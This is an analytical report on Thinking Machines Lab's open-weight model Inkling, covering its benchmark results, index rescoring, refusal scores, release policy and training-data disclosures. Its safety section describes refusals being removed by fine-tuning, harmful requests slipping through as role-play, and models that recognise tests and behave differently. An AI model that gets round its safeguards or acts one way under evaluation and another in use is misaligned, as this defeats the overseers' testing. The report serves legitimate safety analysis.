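| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 38.1% | 80.0% |
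| Inkling | 975 billion | 43.9% | 77.6% |

Larger models generally recall more facts, but there is no such pattern for coding. A likely reason is that a model can use one method to find bugs in thousands of programs, but has to store a singer's birthplace because it can't work it out from other facts. Size isn't the only influence on recall, though. DeepSeek V4 Flash is about as big as Inkling-Small and scored 13.5 points higher, so Thinking Machines Lab could probably have trained Inkling-Small to recall more facts without enlarging it.

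The difference in recall also matters less when a model can look things up. On BrowseComp, where models search the web for facts, Inkling-Small scored 77.4 percent and Inkling 77.1. A company therefore has little reason to pay for Inkling's extra 699 billion parameters for better recall, unless it needs the model to answer without a search tool or the company's own documents.

These results don't show that Inkling's extra size failed to improve its reasoning and coding, because the two models also differ in data, recipe and length of training, and Inkling-Small learned partly from Inkling. A fair test would give Inkling the same pretraining improvements and two extra weeks of reinforcement learning that Inkling-Small had, but the lab has published no such run. Inkling's scores come from the lab's first attempt at training a model of this size, and they are a poor guide to what a 975-billion-parameter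 model can do.

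## Inkling's place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis runs its tests on every model itself, which avoids many of the differences in method that complicate Thinking Machines Lab's own comparisons. It combines the results into a single number, the Intelligence Index. Inkling entered the index at 41 in July 2026, above every other American open-weight model and ten points below the Chinese leader, GLM-5.2. Artificial Analysis then replaced, dropped or revised every test in the index, and by late November Inkling's score was 12, although its weights had not changed.

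### How the index worked in July 2026

The index is a weighted average of test results, on a scale from 0 to 100. On June 16, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1, which was in use when Inkling came out. That version had nine tests, with half the weight on three agentic ones, in which a model works through a job over many steps.

| Test | Weight | Inkling's result | Points toward 41 |
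|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional documents) | 20% | 1238 | 7.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line jobs) | 16% | 55% | 8.8 |
| τ³-Banking (customer service at a bank) | 14% | 24% | 3.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12% | 30% | 3.6 |
| Omniscience, right answers | 8% | 40% | 3.2 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 8% | 46% | 3.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 6% | 87% | 5.2 |
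| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 6% | – | – |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 6% | 5% | 0.3 |
| Omniscience, avoiding false answers | 4% | 37% | 1.5 |

The points are an estimate because GDPval-AA gives a rating instead of a percentage. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes converting the rating on a similar test to a percentage by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. The same conversion turns Inkling's 1238 into 37 percent. With that score, the rows add up to 37 points, so Inkling would need to score about two-thirds on the long-document test to reach 41.

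The same breakdown works for GLM-5.2's lead. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) confirms its score of 51 and gives most of its results. GLM-5.2 scored 78 percent on Terminal-Bench, which accounts for 3.7 points of the lead, and its higher GDPval-AA rating accounts for another 2.8. Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt add about 2.2. GPQA Diamond adds only 0.1, because both models answered nearly 90 percent of its questions correctly.

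Models with similar totals can have quite different strengths. Artificial Analysis gave Inkling-Small a score of 40, one point below Inkling, but measured it at 15 percent on the banking test, compared with Inkling's 24 percent. Inkling-Small made up most of that gap with slightly better results in science, programming and document work.

The index also leaves out two qualities the lab promoted in Inkling. It consists mainly of English text, so Inkling's ability to process sound doesn't raise its score. It also tests models as released, so it doesn't measure how much customers could improve them by fine-tuning.

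### The debut and the rivals that followed

Among American open-weight models, Artificial Analysis placed Inkling three points ahead of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which scored 38. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 29 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 24, but both are far smaller than Inkling, so Nemotron is the more informative comparison.

At least five Chinese open-weight models scored higher than Inkling. GLM-5.2 led them, followed by MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 44, Kimi K2.6 at 43 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro at 42. Only GLM-5.2 was far ahead of Inkling. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had scored 60 in June.

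That comparison was soon out of date. On July 17, two days after Inkling's release, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Moonshot AI's new Kimi K3 a score of 57. Kimi K3 was at first available only through Moonshot's online service, but Lv (2026) reported that the company published the weights on July 27. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost three times as many as Inkling, so it is much harder to run.

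Alibaba followed with Qwen3.8-Max on August 3, and Quartz (2026) reported that the company planned to release the model's weights the next week. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B* dates the open version to August 12. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gives Qwen3.8-Max an index score of 58, second among open models.

Alibaba's small model was a more direct challenge to Inkling. Willison noted on August 17 that Qwen3.8 27B, with 27 billion parameters, had scored 52. Within five weeks, a model with a thirty-sixth of Inkling's parameters had beaten it by 11 points. The test was nearly the same for both models, since Artificial Analysis changed its graders on August 6 but reported that most scores moved by less than a point (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

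### What a GDPval-AA rating means

GDPval-AA asks models to produce the kind of work that professionals deliver, such as reports and spreadsheets. AI judges compare two models' work on the same task and choose the better one. The company turns these choices into Elo ratings, a system that originated in chess. On the standard scale, if one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is

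1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal ratings mean an even chance of winning, and a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss. The following figures apply this formula to Inkling's rating of 1238.

| Opponent | Rating | Inkling's expected wins |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 1000 | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1190 | 57% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1514 | 17% |
| Kimi K3 | 1668 | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1760 | 5% |

Inkling's 48-point lead over Kimi K2.6 is therefore modest, while GLM-5.2 would beat Inkling about five times out of six. The ratings change slightly as the company adds models and comparisons. GLM-5.2's rating, for example, fell from 1524 in June to 1514 in July.

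The judges for the first row are language models, which may favor polished documents over correct ones, so the result doesn't mean that Inkling could replace four out of five professionals. A related test, AA-Briefcase, gives some reason for this concern. It sets tasks from business projects that last several weeks and combines comparisons like these with a checklist of requirements. In July, Inkling-Small was rated 917 and Inkling 839, although they met almost the same share of the requirements (20 and 19 percent). Artificial Analysis attributed much of the gap to Inkling-Small's better presentation.

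The banking test is a useful check because it has a definite standard of success. Inkling passed 24 percent of the cases, slightly more than Kimi K2.6 (21 percent) and DeepSeek V4 Flash (23 percent), and slightly less than GLM-5.2 (27 percent). Artificial Analysis wrote that Inkling "stands out on agentic performance". It did well compared with similar models, but a bank could not use an agent that fails three cases out of four. Qwen3.8-Max passed 51 percent in August, the highest score at the time.

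### Tokens and launch prices

Inkling averaged 25,000 tokens per task on the July index, compared with 43,000 for GLM-5.2, 38,000 for Kimi K2.6 and 37,000 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. This supports the lab's claim that Inkling reasons briefly. But MiniMax-M3 scored three points higher with 24,000 tokens, so Inkling's brevity was not unique.

Inkling's advantage in token efficiency also disappeared on longer tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it used 52,000 tokens per AA-Briefcase task, slightly more than models with similar scores. It averaged 81 turns per task, among the most of any model tested, compared with 34 for Inkling-Small. Inkling's median was 49 turns, so a minority of very long runs raised the average.

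At launch, the lab's prices depended on how much text the model could take into account. GLM-5.2's prices are those of its maker, Z.ai. All prices are per million tokens.

| Service | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling, up to 64,000 tokens of context | $1.87 | $4.68 |
| Inkling, up to 256,000 tokens of context | $3.74 | $9.36 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 |

For an average task, Inkling's 25,000 output tokens would cost 12 cents at the short-context price and 23 cents at the long-context price, while GLM-5.2's 43,000 would cost 19 cents. Inkling's output was therefore cheaper only with the shorter context, and agentic tasks often need the longer one. These figures exclude input tokens, which were more expensive for Inkling and can make up most of the bill when a model rereads its earlier work at every step.

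The lab later cut the price to $1.00 for input and $4.05 for output. On version 5 of the index, Artificial Analysis calculated that Inkling cost $1.35 per task at its "xhigh" effort setting. The "high" setting used fewer than half as many tokens and scored 11, compared with 12 for "xhigh", so most customers would have little reason to pay for the extra reasoning.

### Why 41 became 12

Inkling's score on the index measures how well the model does on a fixed set of tasks, so better rivals can lower its rank but not its score, apart from small shifts in Elo ratings. The score fell from 41 to 12 because Artificial Analysis changed the tests, in three main steps.

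| Version | Introduced | Main changes | Share with private tasks or answers | Inkling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | June 16 | – | 20% | 41 |
| 4.2 | September 4 | GPQA Diamond removed; AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf (long professional documents) added | 40% | – |
| 4.3 | September | Banking test and Terminal-Bench 2.1 replaced | 45% | 25 |
| 5 | October 27 | GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR removed; new coding and science tests added | 60% | 12 |

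The company made the changes for two reasons. Most strong models answered nearly every question on GPQA Diamond correctly, so the test no longer separated them. Developers can also train on public tasks, and Artificial Analysis (2026) presented the private tests as a way to make such gaming harder. The company had reset its scale before, in a January overhaul that left the top models at 50 or below, according to the technology news site VentureBeat.

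The score of 25 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Inkling (Xhigh)*, an undated page in Portuguese. The page lists a revision of AA-Briefcase that came with version 4.3.2 and tests that version 5 removed, so the score dates from some time between September and October 27.

Other models' scores help to show what each change did.

| Model | Version 4.1 or 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Version 5 |
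|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 53 | 57 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August update) | 53 | 36 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52 | 38 | – |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 52 | – | 20 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 42 | 26 | – |
| Inkling | 41 | 25 | 12 |
| Inkling-Small | 40 | – | 13 |

Up to version 4.3, the new tests lowered every model's score. Inkling lost 16 points, as did MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which had started one point higher. Claude Opus 5, one of the strongest models available, scored 12 points lower than it had in August. Inkling's first drop was therefore ordinary for a model of its level.

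Version 5 had a different effect. GPT-6 Astra gained four points while Inkling lost half of its score, which a uniformly harder test would not do. A formula of the kind Epoch AI uses to compare tests helps to explain it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a method that puts models' abilities and tests' difficulties on one scale, and Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to the results of each test. Such a curve can be written as

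expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and a is how sharply the test separates models. Raising D lowers every score. Raising a pushes scores away from 50 percent in both directions. If a doubles and nothing else changes, a model at 53 percent moves to 56 and a model at 25 percent moves to 10. The real scores on version 5 were 57 and 12. The formula describes single tests and not weighted averages, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that version 5 is about twice as good at telling strong models from weak ones.

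Inkling probably got most of its remaining 12 points from two tests. If its July ratings still held, AA-Briefcase would contribute about 2.5 points and Omniscience, the factual test, about 6. The other seven tests, which carry 70 percent of the weight, would together contribute fewer than 4 points, an average score of about 5 percent. That is consistent with Artificial Analysis's (2026) report that most open-weight models scored under 10 percent on Terminal-Bench-Science, a new test of scientific research tasks.

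The scores may be so low because the new tasks are longer and harder, because models have had less chance to train on leaked answers, or both. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to public benchmarks more aggressively, which would make these models' scores fall further when the tests become private. Artificial Analysis changed difficulty and secrecy together, so its scores can't show how much each contributed to Inkling's drop.

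Artificial Analysis's rating of Inkling also depends on the comparison group. On version 4.3, the median score of large open-weight models was 19, and the company rated Inkling above average. On version 5, the median was 23, and the company rated Inkling "among the least intelligent". The median rose even though the tests got harder, which suggests that the group had changed. According to Globaia, a website that had used the index to chart progress since 2023, Artificial Analysis re-scored only the newest models for version 5. Inkling was then being compared mainly with models released after it.

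For comparisons over time, Artificial Analysis now offers a separate Progress Index, built on the same statistical idea as Epoch AI's scale.

### The newer Inkling models on version 5

Scores on the same version of the index do show how much the lab's models improved.

| Model | Total parameters | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 975 billion | 12 | $1.35 |
| Inkling-Small | 276 billion | 13 | $0.20 |
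| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | 31 | $1.18 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26 billion | 20 | $0.59 |

Inkling 2 Small, released on November 5, scored 18 points higher on the index than Inkling-Small. Nearly 10 of those points came from three tests of practical work. Artificial Analysis reported that the score rose from 5 to 46 percent on AutomationBench-AA, which tests office tasks across several business programs, and from 5 to 25 percent on FrontierCode 2.0, which measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept the model's changes. The AA-Briefcase rating was also much higher.

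Some of this gain comes from longer answers. Inkling 2 Small generated about 150,000 tokens per task, four times as many as Inkling-Small, and cost almost six times as much to run. It scores 19 points higher than Inkling and still costs less per task, because its price per output token is a quarter of Inkling's.

Inkling 2 Mini is the clearest measure of the lab's progress, because it scored eight points higher than Inkling on the same tests with less than 3 percent of the parameters. It can also run on a MacBook. Artificial Analysis placed it level with Qwen3.8 27B at about a sixth of the cost per task. It faces stronger competition from closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which scored 28 at $0.15 per task.

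When version 5 appeared, the highest-scoring open-weight models were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, both at 32. Inkling 2 Small scored 31, but this did not yet count as an open-weight result because the lab had not released the model's weights. At launch, the lab had promised to release them but gave no date. Artificial Analysis wrote that once the weights were released, Inkling 2 Small would be the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China.

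Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 at 58, and the best downloadable models trailed it by 26 points. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, but its weights were not yet available. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight contender depends heavily on the index version. It was 3 points on version 4.3 and 12 on version 5. Google's closed model Gemini 4 Carbon took first place a day after version 5 came out.

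### Vals AI's ranking

Vals AI, which runs its own composite index with different tests, ranks Inkling 42nd of 43 models, with a score of 28.1 percent and a margin of error of about one point. That score is on a different scale from Artificial Analysis's 12, but both companies put Inkling near the bottom of their current lists.

Inkling's results vary widely across Vals AI's individual tests. It scores 85.4 percent on MedScribe, a medical test, ranking 30th of 111 models, but scores zero on two other tests.

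## Safety tests and the decision to release the weights

Inkling's modest scores made its weights easier to release, because anyone who wanted to misuse an open-weight model could already download a stronger one. Thinking Machines Lab based its safety case on this comparison. It measured how often Inkling refuses harmful requests, tested what the model could help an attacker do if it didn't refuse, and concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The lab published the refusal scores but not the scores from its tests of dangerous capabilities, which matter more for an open-weight model because anyone can retrain it to stop refusing.

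### What changes when anyone can download a model

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, cut off a customer, and fix a fault for every user at once. It can't do any of this for copies that people have downloaded. Thinking Machines Lab can publish a safer version of Inkling, but people who downloaded the original can keep using it.

Further training can also weaken a model's refusals. Inkling learned to refuse through changes to its weights, and anyone who has the weights can change them again. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a policy post of July 31, 2026, Thinking Machines accepted that refusals are therefore not a durable safeguard in an open-weight model. The lab added that researchers know how shallow refusal training is only because they could study open weights directly.

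A user may weaken the refusals without meaning to. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) warns that ordinary continued training may "inadvertently wash them out". If a law firm fine-tunes Inkling on its contracts, the new model might refuse fewer requests about weapons, even though none of the contracts mentioned weapons. This risk matters especially for Inkling because the lab's main argument for the model is that customers will train it further. A customer who does so can't rely on the published refusal scores and has to test the altered model.

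### How often Inkling refuses

The lab reported two refusal tests. FORTRESS pairs requests related to weapons and violence with harmless questions that look similar. For example, a request for help making a nerve agent might appear alongside a question about how hospitals treat nerve-agent poisoning. StrongREJECT contains only plainly harmful requests.

Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, developed FORTRESS to measure whether a model's safeguards withstand attempts at misuse. Many tests on these subjects measure only a model's knowledge. FORTRESS also includes harmless questions, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

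All the figures below come from the lab, and higher is better.

| Model | FORTRESS, harmful | FORTRESS, harmless | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Inkling-Small | 71.6% | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 86.3% | 90.1% | 99.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 77.6% | 90.5% | 98.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.3% | 90.0% | 98.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.6% | 97.2% | 99.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 54.1% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
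| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.0% | 55.1% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.4% | 98.1% | 98.5% |

These models score about the same on StrongREJECT. DeepSeek V4 Pro ties Inkling on it but scores less than half as high on the harmful FORTRESS requests. Nearly every current model refuses a blunt request for something terrible, so a high StrongREJECT score is weak evidence that a model will refuse a more cleverly phrased one.

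Thinking Machines Lab wrote that Inkling's results on FORTRESS showed the strongest built-in safeguards of any open-weight model it compared. That was true of the five rivals in its July 15 table, but Inkling led Nemotron by only 0.4 points on harmful requests, and its advantage was mainly that it answered more of the harmless ones. Two weeks later, the lab added the open-weight model MiniMax M2.7, which scored 8.3 points higher than Inkling on harmful requests and 5.8 points lower on harmless ones. Which of the two is better depends on how much harm comes from answering a harmful request compared with refusing a harmless one.

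Claude Fable 5 shows how large that trade-off can be. Suppose 1,000 people ask questions like those in FORTRESS, and ten of them mean harm. If the scores are read as rates, Claude would stop about 9.6 of the ten and turn away 445 of the other 990, while Inkling would stop 7.8 and turn away 41. The harmless questions in FORTRESS deliberately resemble dangerous ones, so few ordinary users would notice Claude's extra refusals, but a toxicologist or a security engineer would meet them often. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Inkling on both halves of FORTRESS, so a model can be safer than Inkling without giving up this much usefulness.

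Reading the scores as refusal rates is a simplification. The original paper, *FORTRESS* (2025), measures how risky a model's answers are and how often it refuses harmless questions. Lower is better on both. The paper gave DeepSeek-R1 a risk score of 78 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14. If the lab reported 100 minus the risk score, Inkling's risk score would be 22.

Inkling first learned to answer partly from examples written by Kimi K2.5, yet in the table it scored almost 24 points higher than Kimi on harmful requests, so the lab's own safety training probably had a substantial effect. In the two weeks between Inkling-Small's preview and its release, its score on harmful requests fell from 75.6 to 71.6 percent, while its score on harmless ones rose from 94.1 to 96.9. A general shift toward complying with requests would explain both changes.

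The lab acknowledged that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests presented as role-play or asked indirectly. It advised companies to add separate filters, such as Llama Guard, to check the model's inputs and outputs. These filters help companies protect their customers, but an attacker running a private copy will leave them out.

### Dangerous capabilities without the refusals

Because an attacker may be able to remove the models' refusals, the lab tested how much help the models could give without them. It trained versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The tests covered both what the models knew and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. The lab reported that the altered versions gave no new help with such tasks and remained comparable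 to existing open-weight models.

When a model refuses to explain a step in making a pathogen, testers can't tell whether it is able to. The lab therefore trained a version of Inkling to comply, so that its answers would show what it could do. The lab didn't say whether it also tried to make the model better at biology or hacking. A well-funded attacker could do that, so the results may understate the worst case.

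The lab also ran a broader set of misuse tests, including some in which the model acted as an agent with tools. Another set paired harmful prompts with harmless ones in 17 languages, using text, images and sound. Inkling processes all three, and a refusal learned from written requests might not carry over to spoken ones. In each set, the lab found that Inkling performed similarly to other open-weight models.

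When it released Inkling, the lab mentioned outside testers without naming them. It named four in the July 31 post:

- Scale AI looked for violations of the lab's rules on general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including ones about suicide, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking.
- Apollo Research tested for loss of control, meaning behavior such as scheming against the model's overseers or sabotaging work.

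According to Thinking Machines, the four found either that Inkling's abilities would not meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond existing open-weight models or, where safeguards were the issue, that its safeguards were not meaningfully weaker than those models' safeguards. On loss of control, the lab judged Inkling "materially below frontier capabilities".

The announcement, the policy post and the model card give no scores to support any of these statements. Willison found the model card much shorter than he expected from an American lab. The lab didn't say which open-weight models it used for comparison, or whether it had removed their refusals too. If Inkling without refusals completed 30 percent of the hacking tasks and the best rival completed 50 percent, a small error in the tests wouldn't change the conclusion. If the figures were 30 and 29 percent, "comparable" would still be a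 fair description, but a small error could reverse the order. Publishing details of weapons tests might tell attackers which model to choose, which is a reason to withhold them. An overall score for each subject would reveal much less and would let readers judge the margin.

The loss-of-control tests have a further weakness, which Apollo Research itself has described. Its *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) says that models can increasingly tell a test from real use and change their behavior accordingly. Testers who see only a model's answers may mistake good behavior during the test for good behavior in general. Apollo's *Scheming research* reports that Meta's Muse Spark showed the highest rate of this awareness that Apollo had observed by May 2026. Thinking Machines Lab said Apollo tested Inkling for this awareness, but gave no rate.

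This is less worrying for Inkling than for stronger models, because the lab's case rests partly on what the model can't do. Open weights also provide a remedy, since Apollo wants to examine models' internals instead of only reading their answers, and anyone with the hardware can already do that with Inkling.

### The argument from marginal risk

Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with Inkling available and the risk without it. Thinking Machines argued that if an attacker can already download a model at least as helpful, withholding Inkling protects nobody and deprives everyone else of its benefits. The company added that defenders already have to deal with models at or above Inkling's level.

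A model can increase risk without being the most capable, for instance by being easier to use. The lab said it considered whether Inkling's handling of sound and images, its suitability for customization or its accessibility made harmful abilities easier to exploit. Accessibility is less of a concern for Inkling itself, since even the compressed version needs 600 gigabytes of memory. Inkling-Small fits on a single data-center chip and needed a separate assessment, which the lab carried out.

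The argument is sound for a single release if the tests are accurate. It can fail over many releases, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the best downloadable model can complete 20 percent of a set of tasks relevant to biological weapons, and developers consider an increase of three percentage points too small to matter. Ten releases in a row could each raise the best score by three points and pass, and the last model would complete 50 percent of the tasks.

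Even if every developer set its tolerance at zero and released only models that tested as no more dangerous than the best one available, the baseline could still rise, because measurements are noisy. On a test with 100 tasks, a score near 20 percent has a standard error of about 4 points, so the test can't reliably detect a rise of 3 points. A developer can establish only that it detected no increase, and undetected increases can accumulate over successive releases.

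The baseline can also rise because another developer ignores the rule. Twelve days after Inkling came out, Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a much stronger general model. General test scores can't establish whether Kimi K3 was also more useful to attackers. If it was, every later developer could compare its own model with a more dangerous one, and the least cautious developer would set the standard for all the others.

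Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling 2 Small less than four months after Inkling. The new model was far more capable but still scored slightly below the best open-weight models on the Intelligence Index. A relative standard, which compares a new model with those models, could therefore favor releasing both Inkling and Inkling 2 Small despite the large difference in capability.

If Kimi K3 is already public, the lab can't lower the baseline by withholding a weaker model. That gives defenders of the argument a good reply to the point about other developers, but the reply is less convincing when a release affects what others do. A strong new model can push competitors to publish better ones sooner, and a rule against dangerous releases is harder to establish when many companies have products that the rule could affect. The lab's tests of Inkling couldn't measure these effects.

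A second reply is that a given level of capability becomes less dangerous as society adapts. A model that finds flaws in old software is less useful to attackers once the software's owners have used similar models to find and fix those flaws. This argument may justify a rising baseline in cybersecurity, as long as the repairs keep up. It is less persuasive for biological weapons, because people have no equivalent of a software patch against a new pathogen.

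*Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that the urgent danger comes from the leading companies' unreleased models, which could help build ever stronger successors. It says open-weight models are not capable enough to do this and smaller labs lack the computing power. The author works for a company that serves open-weight models. The argument gives a reason to worry about frontier labs first, but it covers runaway AI development, not attackers who use a downloaded model to write malware.

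Because the baseline keeps rising, developers need a fixed limit. A developer could compare each new model with the open-weight models available on a fixed date, or with what a person can do using only a search engine, and require stronger evidence of safety once the total increase over that baseline passed a certain level. CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* proposes something similar, with stricter conditions for more advanced systems and, in some future cases, weights available only to verified users. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also favors tiers and objects to treating openness as a goal in itself. A fixed limit would work only if it bound most developers. If only Thinking Machines Lab adopted one, it would eventually have to withhold models weaker than those its rivals had already published.

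The lab seems aware that its argument for releasing Inkling won't last. It wrote that the balance will change as its models approach the frontier, and gave Claude Mythos Preview as an example of what is at stake. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that this model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, and had written working attacks without human guidance. Comparing the first open-weight model with such abilities to what people can already download would count against releasing it.

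### The policy of releasing in stages

In the July 31 post, the lab proposed to widen access in stages and to "choose the most open option the evidence supports" at each one. A model might first go to a limited group through the lab's servers, then to the public with monitoring, before the lab finally releases the weights. The lab stressed that this last step isn't automatic.

Giving defenders early access lets them find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave first to a small group of trusted organizations. Vetted safety researchers could examine a model's internals before it is public. Monitored public access then shows how people try to misuse the model while the lab can still respond.

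Hosted fine-tuning, which the lab sells through Tinker, comes between ordinary online access and open weights. Customers can train the model on their own data, but the lab keeps the weights and can monitor use or revoke access. The lab says this offers most of the benefits of openness at a lower risk. It has a financial interest in that conclusion because it charges for hosted fine-tuning, and the conclusion also weakens the case for releasing the weights. Hosted access can't make customers independent of the lab, which matters to those who need to keep their data on their own machines or fear losing the service.

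The lab also hopes to make models that are safer to release. Filtering the pretraining data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, which refusals only hide. Early studies found that removing documents related to weapons lowered scores on dangerous tasks and left unrelated abilities intact. The lab thinks this could work in biology, where much of the knowledge consists of specific experimental findings that a model can't easily deduce. Hacking is probably a harder case, because it draws on the same programming skills that customers want. The lab called all of this an open question and didn't say whether it had filtered Inkling's data this way. The model card says only that filtering "may" have served safety among other purposes.

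On August 24 the lab began offering grants of up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for safety research on open-weight models. The topics include safeguards that survive further training, skills that help defenders more than attackers, ways to estimate marginal risk, and whether ordinary fine-tuning on a narrow task can accidentally make a model misbehave in unrelated ways. The lab had already needed provisional answers to these questions when it decided to release Inkling's weights.

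The policy does not specify what evidence would justify the next stage, what would halt a release, or how the lab would measure society's readiness. The lab promised a more detailed framework covering these points. Until it provides one, outsiders can't check whether a release followed the policy.

### Inkling 2 Small as the first test

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling's weights and its hosted version on the same day, after the outside testing. But on November 5, 2026, it made Inkling 2 Small available on Tinker with closed weights, citing the July policy. Customers could use and fine-tune the model there but couldn't download the fine-tuned versions. The lab said it intended to publish the weights under the Apache 2.0 license the following week, after outside safety testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave).

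This order let the public use the model before the outside tests were complete, which the lab had not allowed with Inkling. That is defensible, because a lab can withdraw a hosted model if testers find something serious. The lab still had to wait for the results before releasing the weights, which cannot be undone.

The short interval is harder to reconcile with the policy's aims. A week may be enough to finish tests already under way, but it gives defenders little time to use the model. By comparison, software makers often get about 90 days to fix a single reported flaw. People had also used early versions of Inkling 2 Small on the coding platform OpenCode under the name Fledge-Alpha, but the lab described that trial as a check on coding performance. The lab also announced a target for releasing the weights before testing was finished, which showed that it expected the model to pass. A delay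 or a refusal to publish would have been better evidence that the stages can change a decision.

It is unclear whether the lab released the weights of Inkling 2 Small on that schedule. The lab did release another second-generation model, Inkling 2 Mini, which Hugging Face presented on November 20. Mini is stronger than Inkling and far more accessible, because it can run on a laptop.

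## What the public documents disclose about data and license

Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, is the only dataset that Thinking Machines Lab has named as training data for Inkling. The lab named it in a summary that the European Union requires from developers of general-purpose AI models. Researchers in Dublin gave the summary a C+, a better grade than most of the largest developers received. Inkling's license allows almost any use, but the lab also published a policy that forbids many uses, and it is unclear whom the policy binds.

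### Three descriptions of the training data

The lab describes its data in Inkling's model card, in a general statement about all of its models, and in the EU summary.

| | Model card | General statement | EU summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public, third-party and synthetic | Public, partners' and synthetic | The same kinds; names Common Crawl |
| Size | – | "Trillions of tokens" | Highest band for text, images, audio and video |
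| Crawling | – | – | Text and images, 2025 to 2026 |
| Licensed data | – | "Access agreements" with partners | Text and images |
| User data | – | May include details people share with the lab | None |
| Synthetic data | Yes, no details | Yes, no details | Text and images; no model named |

Inkling's model card has three short entries on data and license. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation* adds that the lab began collecting data in 2025, and that the data may include copyrighted material and personal information such as names. This document describes the lab's "general practices, not specific to any single model", so readers can't tell which parts apply to Inkling.

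Willison had expected a longer model card, and wrote that the general statement was even shorter, with "almost nothing of interest in it". He praised the license and welcomed another American open-weight model. His post includes no reply from the lab and doesn't discuss the EU summary, which answers part of his complaint.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Pretraining used 45 trillion tokens of all kinds, so text probably made up more than a fifth.

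The size bands show little else. At Inkling's rate of ten tokens per second, a million hours of audio comes to only 36 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the total. The lab would have ticked the same box if it had used a hundred times as much. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, kept the bands vague to protect developers' trade secrets, according to its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

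The lab licensed text and images from rightsholders or their representatives, and obtained other text, images, audio and video from third parties. It doesn't name any of these suppliers. The Commission doesn't ask who licensed data to the lab, and it asks for the names of other private datasets only if those datasets are publicly known.

The lab also used crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically, to collect text and images, including academic papers and code. It did not tick audio or video under crawling, so its recordings apparently came from public datasets and outside suppliers. The lab hasn't named these suppliers, though a musician may have to ask them whether a song is in the data.

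The lab said that it did not train Inkling on conversations with the model or on data from its other products. This matters to Tinker customers, who upload their own data. The general statement mentions details that people share with the lab, but this may refer to other models.

### What the EU summary leaves out

The Commission asks developers to name every public dataset that makes up more than 3 percent of their public data for a given medium. The lab wrote that its large datasets "include" Common Crawl, which is mostly text, but didn't specify which of the archive's regular releases it used. It named no public video datasets. If none exceeded 3 percent, the lab must have used at least 34 public video datasets, because 33 could make up at most 99 percent. That is possible, but "include" could also mean that the lab didn't list all its large datasets.

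For crawled data, the Commission asks for the crawler's name and the most important websites. Large companies should list the top 10 percent of sites by volume, and smaller ones the top 5 percent or 1,000 sites, whichever is lower. The lab entered "N/A" for the crawler's name and listed broad subjects, such as academic and mathematical content, instead of websites.

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away, and the lab says its policy is for crawlers to respect that file. But rules in the file identify crawlers by name. An owner who doesn't know what the lab's crawler is called can exclude it only by blocking every crawler that the file doesn't expressly allow.

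These gaps are common. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, reported that no developer had named the websites it crawled (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*).

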